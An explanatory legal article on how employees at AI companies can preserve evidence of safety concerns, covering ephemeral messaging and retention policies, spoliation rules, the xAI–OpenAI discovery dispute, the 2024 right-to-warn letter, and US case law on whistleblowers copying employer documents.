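# How AI lab employees can preserve evidence of safety concerns when internal records are ephemeral

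## Why might no company record of a safety concern survive?

An AI company employee who wants to preserve evidence of a safety problem needs lasting proof of the problem and of who knew about it. The problem might be a model released before its testers had finished, or a safeguard that the company announced but never built. Staff at developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI are often the only people who can see such problems, and since 2024 some of them have publicly asked for more freedom to report them. A regulator, court or journalist who receives a report will want evidence to check it against. In most workplace disputes, that evidence is the company's own email and chat. An AI company may have deleted both, often lawfully, and it controls whatever it has kept. The relevant rules are mainly those of the United States, where most of the leading developers have their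 headquarters.

Ephemeral messages are set to delete themselves after a fixed time. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, offers this feature, as does XChat, X's messaging service. Signal erases a message from the sender's phone a set time after it is sent, and from the recipient's phone a set time after it is read. Signal's operator holds no readable copy, so there is normally no record to search later unless someone happened to take a screenshot.

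Ordinary office systems delete records too, only more slowly. A retention policy sets how long a company keeps each kind of record, such as seven years for contracts and ninety days for chat. Software then deletes the records automatically, so a message can disappear without anyone reviewing it. Suppose an engineer writes to her manager in April that a filter meant to block dangerous biology questions fails half the time, and he replies that the launch date won't change. The exchange would be gone within a week if the chat used a one-week timer, and by the end of July under a ninety-day policy. If someone misuses the model in October, the engineer and her manager may have only their memories of the exchange, and those may differ.

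Companies have lawful reasons to delete records, including customers' privacy, the cost of storing and searching old files, and the risk of theft by criminals or foreign governments. In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court accepted that businesses commonly write retention policies partly to keep information from outsiders, including the government.

### When the deleting has to stop

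A lawsuit brings discovery, the stage in which each side must hand over relevant records, including those that hurt its own case. Courts impose a duty to preserve these records so that they still exist when discovery begins. Companies usually meet this duty with a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting records because a lawsuit or investigation is under way or expected. The company's lawyers tell the people likely to have relevant material to keep everything on the subject, and the IT department turns off automatic deletion for their accounts. The IT department may be unable to do this for an app on a personal phone, so each person has to turn off the deletion timer themselves. Losing or destroying evidence despite a legal duty to preserve it is called spoliation.

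The duty to preserve evidence can begin before anyone files a complaint. In a court brief against xAI, Musk's AI company, OpenAI (2026) quoted the test from a 2010 Texas decision, *Lopez v. Kempthorne*, under which a party must preserve evidence once it has notice that the evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to future litigation. The person planning to sue is therefore often the first to owe the duty, since nobody else knows that a suit is coming. An official investigation that a company can reasonably foresee has much the same effect. The duty falls on the parties and likely parties to the dispute, and they owe it to the court rather than to their opponent. It binds individuals as well as companies. In *Herzig v. Arkansas Foundation for Medical Care* (2019), which OpenAI also cited, the judge faulted the plaintiffs, who were suing their former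 employer, for switching to Signal.

The engineer's message in April does not trigger a legal duty to preserve records, because nobody has suffered harm or threatened a claim, and no agency has asked a question. The possibility that a powerful model might one day hurt somebody is not enough. Every business could be sued someday, and if that were sufficient, no company could ever delete anything. Some industries must keep records even when there is no dispute. US securities brokers, for example, must keep their business communications for at least three years. No comparable general rule requires private companies to keep their staff's everyday messages.

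A company's legal duty to preserve records of a safety concern may begin only after some of them have been deleted. The duty can arise when an injured user's lawyer writes to the company, a regulator requests documents, or the engineer who raised the concern loses her job and says she will sue. From then on, the company must keep the records it still has. Messages that had already expired are not covered, and their loss was not spoliation because the company had no duty to preserve them at the time.

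A court order to preserve records can do little if it comes late, as a case from outside AI shows. In March 2025 the watchdog group American Oversight sued over a Signal group chat among senior Trump administration officials, several of whom had automatic deletion switched on. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Judge James Boasberg ordered the officials to preserve any records of the chat from 11 to 15 March. American Oversight later complained that no official had sworn to saving the whole chat. Boasberg later declined to order the recovery of messages already deleted.

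### What a court can do about lost messages

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records in federal lawsuits. It provides a remedy only if a party should have preserved the record because litigation was under way or expected, the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the other side can't get the same information elsewhere, for example from a recipient who kept a copy.

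If the case passes those tests, the judge asks whether the loss has prejudiced the other side, meaning damaged its ability to argue its case. If it has, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as extra questioning of witnesses at the deleting party's expense or permission to tell the jury about the loss.

A judge may impose the severe sanctions only after finding that the party acted with intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation. The judge may then presume that the lost material was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or end the case by dismissal or default judgment. Negligence is not enough, even if it is gross; the drafters wrote the 2015 version of the rule partly to overrule courts that had imposed these sanctions for negligent losses. In *BHI Energy v. KVP Holdings* (2024), a federal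 court in Texas held that a judge who finds intent need not separately find prejudice.

Intent is hard to prove because the best evidence of why people chose disappearing messages may have disappeared too, but courts have still found it. In 2023 Judge James Donato, in the antitrust litigation over Google's Play app store, found that Google had left employees to decide whether to keep chats that would otherwise be deleted after 24 hours, and that it had intended to keep their contents out of the litigation. Jurors at the trial that December were told they could infer that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), a California judge imposed case-ending sanctions after a chief executive introduced a disappearing-message app and told staff that they had "better" use it.

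Destroying records can also be a crime. Under section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, hides or falsifies a record, intending to obstruct a federal agency's investigation or its handling of a matter within its jurisdiction, faces up to twenty years in prison. Congress enacted the section in 2002, after staff at Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the collapsed energy company Enron, shredded papers about their client. The law can apply before an investigation opens, if the person was anticipating one. It covers employees as well as executives, including an employee who deletes her own notes to keep them from an agency. Only prosecutors can bring a charge, though, and they must prove intent. Their case would be weak if a timer that someone set long before, for ordinary reasons, deleted the records.

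### The allegations against xAI

The most detailed public account of disappearing messages inside an AI company comes from a lawsuit that xAI and X Corp., the owner of X, filed against Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. They alleged that the deal that put ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system unlawfully shut out rivals such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. On 2 February 2026 OpenAI asked the court to act against what it called the "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence. It attached a sworn declaration by xAI's former chief financial officer, who had worked there from April to July 2025.

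He described disappearing messages as "the default way to communicate within the company". John Hering, an xAI investor and friend of Musk, had told him to follow the practice as soon as he was hired. He swore that senior leaders discussed business almost exclusively on Signal and that he saw employees at all levels using it. He wrote to Musk about business only on Signal and XChat, and Musk set those messages to delete within one week. The messages covered topics including strategy, financial performance, and how Grok compared with competitors' products. He had seen email used less at xAI than at any other company in his twenty-five-year career.

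He also said that the more sensitive a message was, the less time executives could see it. If he is right about the timers, the messages most useful as evidence disappeared first, presumably including any warning that a model was unsafe. Although xAI and Musk were in litigation with OpenAI throughout his employment, he did not recall anyone advising him to preserve documents for it, or ever receiving a preservation notice.

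These are an adversary's allegations, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the witness now worked for it. His failure to recall a notice also doesn't prove that xAI sent none. His evidence about intent, the most important question under Rule 37(e), is only suggestive. He believed, from his dealings with Musk, that the short timers were there "to ensure that communications were not preserved". OpenAI went further, arguing that xAI had adopted them to keep evidence from its opponents in court. But a company that feared leaks, or rivals poaching its plans, would also want its most sensitive messages to disappear fastest.

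The duty's starting date is also open to argument. OpenAI pointed to 10 June 2024, the day Apple and OpenAI announced their deal, when Musk attacked it online and threatened to ban Apple devices from his companies. An angry post about phones does not necessarily show that he expected to sue. The case for a duty is stronger by the summer of 2025, when xAI was weeks from filing its complaint and could hardly deny that it expected to sue.

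xAI's answer to the charge of using ephemeral messages is known mainly through its opponent. OpenAI had asked the plaintiffs to admit that since June 2024 their executives and employees had sent relevant messages with such tools. By OpenAI's account, they first objected that the question was irrelevant. On 31 December 2025 they repeated the objection, added that they were not currently aware of any such communications, and on that basis denied the request. OpenAI replied that nobody is currently aware of a message that has erased itself, and that the plaintiffs had not shown they had asked their own executives. At that point, it told the court, they had produced no emails, texts, Signal messages or XChats at all.

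In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026), dated 13 May, Magistrate Judge Hal Ray gave X and xAI until 3 June to finish producing the missing XChats and text messages and to hand over relevant emails from Musk's Tesla and SpaceX accounts. He did not decide whether anyone had destroyed evidence. The companies said they were still gathering the messages, which suggests that some XChats had survived. He reasoned that a company controls the accounts its executives use for company business, so moving a conversation elsewhere does not exempt it from discovery. In the copyright suit brought by *The New York Times*, a judge in New York similarly ordered OpenAI to produce some employees' direct messages on X, SDNY Blog reported, although OpenAI had argued that California law barred it from asking staff for access.

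X and xAI objected to the Texas order. OpenAI responded on 29 May that the two companies had so far produced ten emails written by Musk, two of his text exchanges and none of his Signal or XChat messages, according to MLex's *OpenAI says US judge should reject X's objection to producing Musk messages* (2026). MLex's *X Corp. defends objection to producing Musk messages in US antitrust suit* (2026) reported X Corp.'s reply that Musk was not a plaintiff, that no one was refusing to cooperate, and that OpenAI should seek the Tesla and SpaceX emails from those companies. District Judge Mark Pittman rejected the objection in June, according to 9to5Mac's *Court orders Elon Musk to turn over Tesla and SpaceX emails*. Katz (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* that by mid-September the plaintiffs had resolved their claims against Apple, while the case against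 OpenAI continued.

OpenAI has faced the same kind of allegation, also from litigants. In July 2026, *The New York Times* and other news organisations asked a federal judge to sanction it for allegedly deleting logs of ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

### Where this leaves an employee

OpenAI spent months trying to get its opponents' messages, even with a pending case, expensive lawyers and a former insider willing to testify. An employee with a safety concern usually has no pending case. Someone else's lawsuit may not reveal the concern either, because discovery covers only what is relevant to the claims in that suit. The Texas plaintiffs argued that Apple had publicly praised the safety of OpenAI's products while limiting its own employees' use of them. Ray ordered Apple to hand over its internal AI policies but refused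 a request for all the documents behind them because the case was about competition. The court also denied a request concerning Jan Leike, who had helped lead safety research at OpenAI until he resigned in May 2024. 9to5Mac quoted the court as citing his lack of involvement in the Apple work and the timing of his departure.

A safety warning can disappear within a week without anyone having a duty to keep it. If it survives, it may be in files that no court has reason to examine. A witness can still testify about a message that no longer exists, but an engineer who warned her manager in April may by October have no evidence except her memory or a personal record she made at the time.

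## What did the 2024 right-to-warn letter ask for?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff speak about the technology's dangers without retaliation. The letter grew out of a dispute over OpenAI's exit paperwork for departing employees.

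### OpenAI's exit agreements

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years there, spent mostly on forecasting. The exit agreement OpenAI offered him contained a non-disparagement clause, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even with public facts. Another term barred signers from revealing that the agreement existed. The agreement also prohibited anything that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders. Someone who signed and later wrote a critical blog post could in principle owe more in damages than they owned, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post.

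Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI they had already earned as part of their pay. Kokotajlo refused, even though his equity was worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. On 11 May he explained on LessWrong that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

By refusing, he kept only the right to criticise OpenAI using information that was already public. He noted that he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, in which he promised not to disclose the company's non-public information.

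Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox published OpenAI's exit terms on 17 May. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, replied the next day that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote of the threat to take it back, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", in a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

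Vox then published leaked company documents showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Business Insider reported that Altman's signature was on incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but it gave outsiders evidence to weigh against his account. In a court declaration in April 2025, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported Elon Musk's side in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

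OpenAI soon wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard papers and to release people from existing ones, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. William Saunders, a former safety researcher who had signed, was still uneasy because OpenAI had told him only that it did not intend to enforce the agreement. He told TIME that he might lose access to equity worth millions of dollars by giving an interview.

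### The signatories and their four principles

Kokotajlo organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, another former OpenAI employee. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group without charge. Eleven of the thirteen signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name, and he said that he had nothing he currently wanted to warn about. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

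The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". This principle responded directly to OpenAI's exit papers and did not restrict confidentiality agreements.

Second, the letter asked companies for a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees could check for themselves that nobody could identify them. An ordinary company hotline would fall short because employees must trust the operator's promise of anonymity.

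Under the third principle, a company would support "a culture of open criticism" and let staff raise concerns with any of those recipients or with the public. Staff would have to appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what an AI developer knows about its own models could qualify.

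The fourth principle went furthest, asking companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they said, employees should remain free to take their concerns to the public. The letter did not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. It also did not repeat the condition about trade secrets here, so it is unclear whether an employee could publish a test result that was both a trade secret and proof of a danger.

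### Is it true that whistleblower law doesn't cover AI risks?

The signatories' main legal argument was that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also feared retaliation. OpenAI had dismissed safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that April, and he said this was partly because he had sent the board a memo about security.

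Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, largely supported the legal argument. They wrote that the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies was California's general whistleblower statute, which covered only reports of lawbreaking. They imagined a company whose internal tests show that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under competitive pressure, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. An employee reports the results confidentially to a government agency, and the company fires her. They doubted that she would have any legal recourse, because it was unclear whether the company had broken the law.

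Legislators had precedents for closing the gap in protection for AI staff, because the law already protects some other workers who report dangers, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It covers federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger and railroad workers who report hazardous safety or security conditions.

The signatories' claim is too broad in one respect. Even if a risk is unregulated, the law may still cover a company's conduct around it. Bullock and Arnold noted that after a disaster a prosecutor might well find a broad criminal law that applied to their imaginary company. A company that misleads investors about safety may break securities law, and in July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's agreements. But an employee has to decide whether to speak before any court has ruled, and she would need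 the internal results to show that a public statement about testing was false.

### Nothing about evidence

The letter made no request about documents, such as asking companies to let employees keep copies of what they had seen or to retain safety records for any length of time. A company could have adopted all four principles and still set every internal discussion of safety to be deleted automatically after a week.

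That matters because a warning without proof is easy to deny. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in *The New York Times*' article about the letter, which concerned Microsoft's search engine, Bing. He said some of his colleagues thought that Microsoft had put an updated GPT-4 into Bing without testing it properly first. Microsoft denied this at the time. Readers had no testing record to compare with either the denial or the former employee's account of what his colleagues believed. Platformer acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed so thin.

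The dispute over the exit agreements had gone differently a few weeks earlier. Vox had the documents, some of them signed, so OpenAI could not plausibly deny that the terms existed, and it changed its policy. The documents were probably not the only reason for the change, since the terms were also embarrassing, easy to understand and easy to give up.

Some of the letter's concessions would make proof harder to obtain. The most convincing evidence of a dangerous model might be the test results themselves, or the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard. If an employee left those out to protect trade secrets, others would lack the details they need to check her warning. Anonymity also makes a warning harder to prove. A regulator can question a named witness closely and judge whether to believe her, whereas an anonymous report depends more on the documents that come with it. If only five people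 received a document, sending it may also reveal who sent it.

Records may expire while employees try internal channels first. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and normally to give an update within thirty. It sets no deadline for AI safety concerns, which it handles separately. If the engineer who warned her manager in April had used such a channel, messages on a one-week timer could have expired well before she heard the outcome. Her report would at least have created a record of when the company learned of the problem, but the company would hold that record too.

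### How the companies and critics responded

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to its anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). TIME's *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers From the Public* reported that Google DeepMind did not comment publicly. Saunders had little confidence in OpenAI's committee as a check on Altman, because Altman sat on it.

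Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, publicly criticised the letter. He agreed that whistleblowers need some protection, but argued that its proposals would let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement, and that such information could be dangerous in the wrong hands. He thought it would have been enough to ask for freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. In a post that TIME quoted, he wrote that safety work depends on colleagues trusting each other with confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". He expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they feared that those researchers might go public.

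Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed about the meetings. She said colleagues had included her in discussions of product launches, knowing she might delay the launches, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Achiam also overstated how much freedom the signatories wanted, since they accepted that employees should first use an adequate internal process where one existed. But he had found a real weakness in the fourth principle, which named nobody to judge whether that process had failed and so left the decision to the employee. His worry also matters for preserving evidence, because people who expect a colleague to publish their messages may write fewer of them or use apps that erase them.

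### Which requests had the companies met by late 2026?

The request about non-disparagement made the most progress, almost entirely through company policy. After OpenAI backed away from such terms, an Anthropic co-founder said in July 2024 that Anthropic had been removing them from its severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, grades AI companies on safety, including whether these agreements can block safety reports. According to AIWI, Anthropic received 10 out of 10 on this measure in the January 2026 edition, OpenAI and Google received 7 each, and five companies, including Meta and xAI, received 0.

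A company can withdraw a promise, and Bullock and Arnold observed that OpenAI's retreat did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such terms, so other developers could still do the same. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would stop contracts from overriding the reporting rights it creates. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (August 2026), Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still urging Congress to strengthen the proposals before it.

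Companies have only partly met the request for anonymous reporting. OpenAI's hotline opened in April 2024, two months before the letter. The company says it cannot identify anonymous callers from the line's metadata, but employees cannot verify this. Its own compliance team runs the line and decides whether a safety concern goes to the board's committee. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published, but found no direct route to the committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome. At that point, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a policy, and Anthropic had published one covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. California's 2025 AI law also requires anonymous channels, but Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower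 Protections* (2025) reported that late amendments narrowed the group of employees it protects.

Employees whose concerns rest on confidential information still mostly cannot criticize their company publicly. OpenAI tells staff that they may report to outside authorities without informing the company. Its policy mentions protection for going to the press or civil society groups only in an appendix for the European Union, and only in limited circumstances. One of these is a reasonable belief that, if the employee went to an authority, "evidence may be concealed or destroyed". In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among Google DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what they could say.

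No leading developer is known to have accepted the fourth principle, on publishing confidential information as a last resort. The federal bill would not require developers to accept it either, because the bill covers reports to government officials or within the company, but not disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. OpenAI (2026) cited US national security when it announced that its revised policy still prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets under confidentiality agreements. The policy makes an exception for protected disclosures, which are reports that the law protects from punishment.

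Unlike the letter, OpenAI's policy also covers records. Misconduct under the policy includes failing to keep records under a legal hold and using communication channels the company has not approved. Under theft, the policy lists taking OpenAI's documents outside its IT system, "unless protected by law".

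## What may an employee keep under a confidentiality agreement?

OpenAI's exception for taking documents when the law protects doing so is narrower than it sounds. Most confidentiality agreements at technology companies forbid employees to take any internal document home. Lawyers use the term "document self-help" for copying an employer's documents without permission to support a report or a legal claim. US courts have sometimes excused it when the employee took a few relevant papers and gave them only to a lawyer or a government agency, but they have been much harsher on people who copied thousands of files.

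### What the agreements say

A new employee at a US technology company usually signs one agreement that covers both confidentiality and ownership of inventions. It typically defines confidential information as anything non-public that the employee learns through the job, even if it isn't marked secret. At an AI developer, that would include test results, training methods, launch dates and what people said at a safety meeting. The definition usually excludes public facts and the employee's general skills.

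Mary Cafasso signed a fairly ordinary confidentiality agreement with General Dynamics C4 Systems, a technology company that works for the US military. Judge Ronald Gould quoted its terms in *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011). She could use confidential information only for her assigned duties and could not remove materials from the premises without a corporate officer's written consent. She had to hand over the materials and any copies when she left or whenever the company asked.

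A ban on removing papers from the premises has less effect now that people work on laptops at home. Many companies therefore also prohibit forwarding work email to a private account or saving files to a personal phone or cloud drive. OpenAI's rule about documents leaving its IT system serves the same purpose.

Notes that an employee makes for her work normally belong to the company too. Section 2860 of the California Labor Code gives the employer "everything which an employee acquires by virtue of his employment", apart from pay. An engineer's log of her test runs belongs to the company even if she bought the notebook. Ownership is less clear for a diary entry she writes at home about her manager's reply. She didn't write it for the job, but it may contain confidential information, and the company could argue that she has to return it.

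An engineer can keep information in her memory, in notes written in her own words, or in a copy of the company's file. Both the legal risk and the value as proof rise in that order. Remembering a finding doesn't breach the agreement, which limits only how she uses it and whom she tells. If the engineer who found that her company's biology filter failed half the time keeps that finding only in her memory, she has nothing to return when she leaves.

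An employee who writes a fact down creates a new record without removing one of the company's. The note may still break a strictly worded agreement, especially if she keeps it on a personal device, but the company would find it harder to show any harm. The more detailed the note is, the closer it comes to a copy. If she transcribes a whole table of results, or the exact prompts that got past the filter, she has more or less copied the record by hand.

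A copy of a record is the strongest evidence an employee can keep, because nobody can say that she misremembered the contents. Keeping one is also the clearest breach of the agreement, because the clauses on removing and returning materials both apply to it.

### What an employer can't forbid

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, limits these agreements. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, the general whistleblower statute, bars employers from adopting rules that stop staff from telling a government agency about what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking. Under Section 232.5, staff may discuss their working conditions with anyone, and an employer may not require them to keep quiet, make them sign away that right, or punish them for using it.

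Section 232.5 doesn't define "working conditions". An engineer's complaint that her team had two days to test a model, or that managers pressured testers to approve it, seems to qualify. Her finding that the model helps people make a pathogen probably doesn't, because it describes the product rather than the job. The section also doesn't permit her to disclose proprietary information, trade secrets or legally privileged material without her employer's consent. She could tell a reporter how little time her team had, but the section wouldn't permit her to hand over the test results.

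Federal labour law also limits these agreements. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees, unionised or not, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, has used Section 7 against confidentiality rules broad enough to stop staff discussing pay or conditions. To be protected, the activity must concern employees' interests as employees. It must also be concerted, which generally means that the employee acts with colleagues, speaks for them or tries to get them to act. A group of evaluators who protested together about impossible deadlines would have a good argument for protection, but the argument would be weak for a researcher who acted alone to warn the public about a model.

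Supervisors don't have section 7 rights. The Act counts people as supervisors, whatever their job title, if they use independent judgement in tasks such as hiring, dismissing, disciplining, assigning or responsibly directing other employees. A "lead" who only coordinates a project may therefore have these rights. The head of a safety team who chooses its members almost certainly doesn't. People who sit in on release decisions are thus among the least likely to have this protection.

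Workers used the California limits against Google in a lawsuit that began in 2016. They sued under a state law that lets employees seek penalties on California's behalf. They alleged that Google's confidentiality rules kept staff from discussing working conditions or reporting lawbreaking, and that a training programme told them not to write messages concluding that the company had broken the law. Google called the suit baseless and said its rules protected business information and left staff free to raise workplace concerns. In 2020 a California appeals court revived claims that a trial judge had dismissed as a matter for the federal labour board. Google later settled for $27 million, so no court ruled on whether the rules were unlawful. The training allegation bears most on evidence, because if staff avoid writing down their legal concerns, few records of those concerns will exist.

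Contracts generally can't stop an employee from talking to the government. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity for some confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, and a Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids agreements that impede reports to that agency. But the right to tell an agency about a document doesn't necessarily include the right to copy it first, and judges have decided that question case by case.

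### When the company fires someone for copying

An employee fired for copying documents can usually challenge the dismissal only under a law against retaliation. The court must then decide whether that law protects the copying or only the complaint the copying was meant to support. Judge Ronald Lee Gilman, of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, addressed that question in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008).

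Kathleen Niswander, a claims manager, joined a class action that accused her employer, an insurer, of discriminating against women in pay. The lawyers for the class asked each member for documents that might support the case. She sent what she had, along with confidential claim files that contained nothing about the alleged discrimination, according to Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case* (2008). She thought the files would help her remember times when her supervisor had punished her for joining the suit. The lawyers gave the papers to the insurer in discovery, and the insurer fired her for breaking its privacy policy.

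The court ruled for the insurer. Title VII, the main federal law against workplace discrimination, protects employees who participate in a discrimination case and those who oppose discrimination in other reasonable ways. Producing relevant documents in discovery can count as participation. But the claim files had nothing to do with unequal pay, and Niswander admitted she had never thought they did. According to passages of the opinion quoted in Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Protected activity does not protect theft of confidential information* (2008), her case would have been different if the files had supported her claim, or if she had reasonably believed they did.

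To decide whether she had opposed discrimination in a reasonable way, the judges looked at six things:

- how she obtained the documents
- to whom she gave them
- what they contained, including how confidential and how relevant they were
- why she handed them over, and whether she was answering a discovery request
- how far the employer's privacy policy reached
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

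Only the first two arguably favoured her. She had the files through her work and gave them only to her lawyers. The judges did not want to encourage employees to "rifle through confidential files looking for evidence" that might be useful later.

Plunkett Cooney's *Terminating Employees for Breach of a Confidentiality Policy may be Illegal* recounts the court's suggestion that Niswander could have taken notes of the incidents she thought were retaliation. Notes would have jogged her memory at least as well as other people's insurance files. They would be less useful to an engineer who claims that a company document contradicts the company's public statement. Her notes would show what she believed the document said, and the company could reply that she misread it.

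New Jersey's Supreme Court built on the Sixth Circuit's test two years later, and this time the employee won. Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive at Curtiss-Wright, believed the company had promoted a less qualified man over her because of her sex. Justice Hoens wrote in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp* (2010) that Quinlan consulted lawyers and then, without their knowledge, began going through files her job allowed her to see. She copied more than 1,800 pages, some with colleagues' Social Security numbers and salaries, and gave the copies to the lawyers.

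Curtiss-Wright found out during her discrimination lawsuit and at first did nothing. A few weeks later she received, through her work, a performance appraisal of the man who had got the promotion, and she copied that too. Her lawyers used it when they deposed him, and the company fired her, calling what she had done theft.

The court adopted seven factors, most of them close to the Sixth Circuit's. One of the additions is whether the disclosure unduly disrupted the employer's business. Another is how good a reason the employee had for copying a document instead of describing it to her lawyer, who could then have asked for it in discovery. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, noted that the test favours an employee who comes across a document in her ordinary duties and counts against one who rummages through someone else's files.

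According to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim*, the court held that Quinlan's copying failed the test, so Curtiss-Wright could have fired her for copying either the 1,800 pages or the appraisal. But the law did protect her lawyers' use of the appraisal, because she had given it only to them, it bore directly on her claim, she had some basis for thinking the company would not produce it in discovery, and its use did not threaten the company's operations. The jury had found that Curtiss-Wright fired her because of that use, and the court restored an award of about $8.7 million, more than half of it punitive damages.

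Whether Quinlan won depended on which of two closely connected acts the jury thought her employer was punishing, and an employee can't plan around a distinction like that. If Curtiss-Wright had dismissed her as soon as it learned about the 1,800 pages, she would probably have lost the retaliation claim. The Mondaq article, which a law firm wrote for employers, advised them to decide quickly on discipline when they discover copying.

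Both decisions also rested on laws against discrimination. Quinlan could ask a court to balance her interests against her employer's because New Jersey law protected people who pursue a discrimination claim. If no law protects an engineer's warning about a model, as the right-to-warn signatories feared, the engineer has no retaliation claim in which a judge could balance those interests.

### When the company sues for breach of contract

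An employer can also sue an employee for breaching the agreement, even after the employee has left. General Dynamics sued Cafasso for this, and she lost on every point.

She was the company's chief scientist/technologist and worked in the office that managed its inventions. She came to believe that General Dynamics was hiding new inventions that the government had a contractual right to use. She reported this and asked for an audit, but the company did not do one. After she learned that her job was ending, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. She chose what to take by file and folder names, without looking at any individual document. When something seemed worth investigating, she testified, "I just grabbed the whole folder".

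General Dynamics noticed within days of her departure and got a court order for the return of the files. Two days after that order, Cafasso sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. Her fraud claim failed because she could not identify any false claim for payment. Her retaliation claim also failed, because the executive who closed her office testified that he had not known about her complaints, and she had no evidence to the contrary. General Dynamics then won its own claim for breach of the confidentiality agreement, a permanent injunction, and part of its legal fees.

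Cafasso admitted that taking the files broke the agreement. She asked the judges to refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce it against someone exposing fraud on the government. Gould saw "some merit" in such an exception but did not decide whether to adopt it. Even if the court did, he wrote, an employee would have to justify why taking the documents "was reasonably necessary" to pursue the claim. Cafasso would have difficulty doing that for papers she had not looked at, and during the lawsuit she had refused to identify which ones supported her case. Her contact with government investigators did not excuse the quantity she took either. Gould reasoned that an exception broad enough to cover her conduct would make any confidentiality agreement unenforceable if the employee later sued over fraud on the government.

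Some trial judges have given more protection to whistleblowers who took fewer documents. A Federal Bar Association article (2016) discussed a case involving Masimo, a medical-device maker, in which the court reasoned that without such protection, a company could silence whistleblowers and make them complicit in possible fraud. The court also relied on the False Claims Act's requirement that people who sue under it give the government their material evidence. In *Head v. Kane Co.*, the employer counterclaimed against a man who had kept documents although his separation agreement required him to return them all, and the court declined to enforce the agreement against him.

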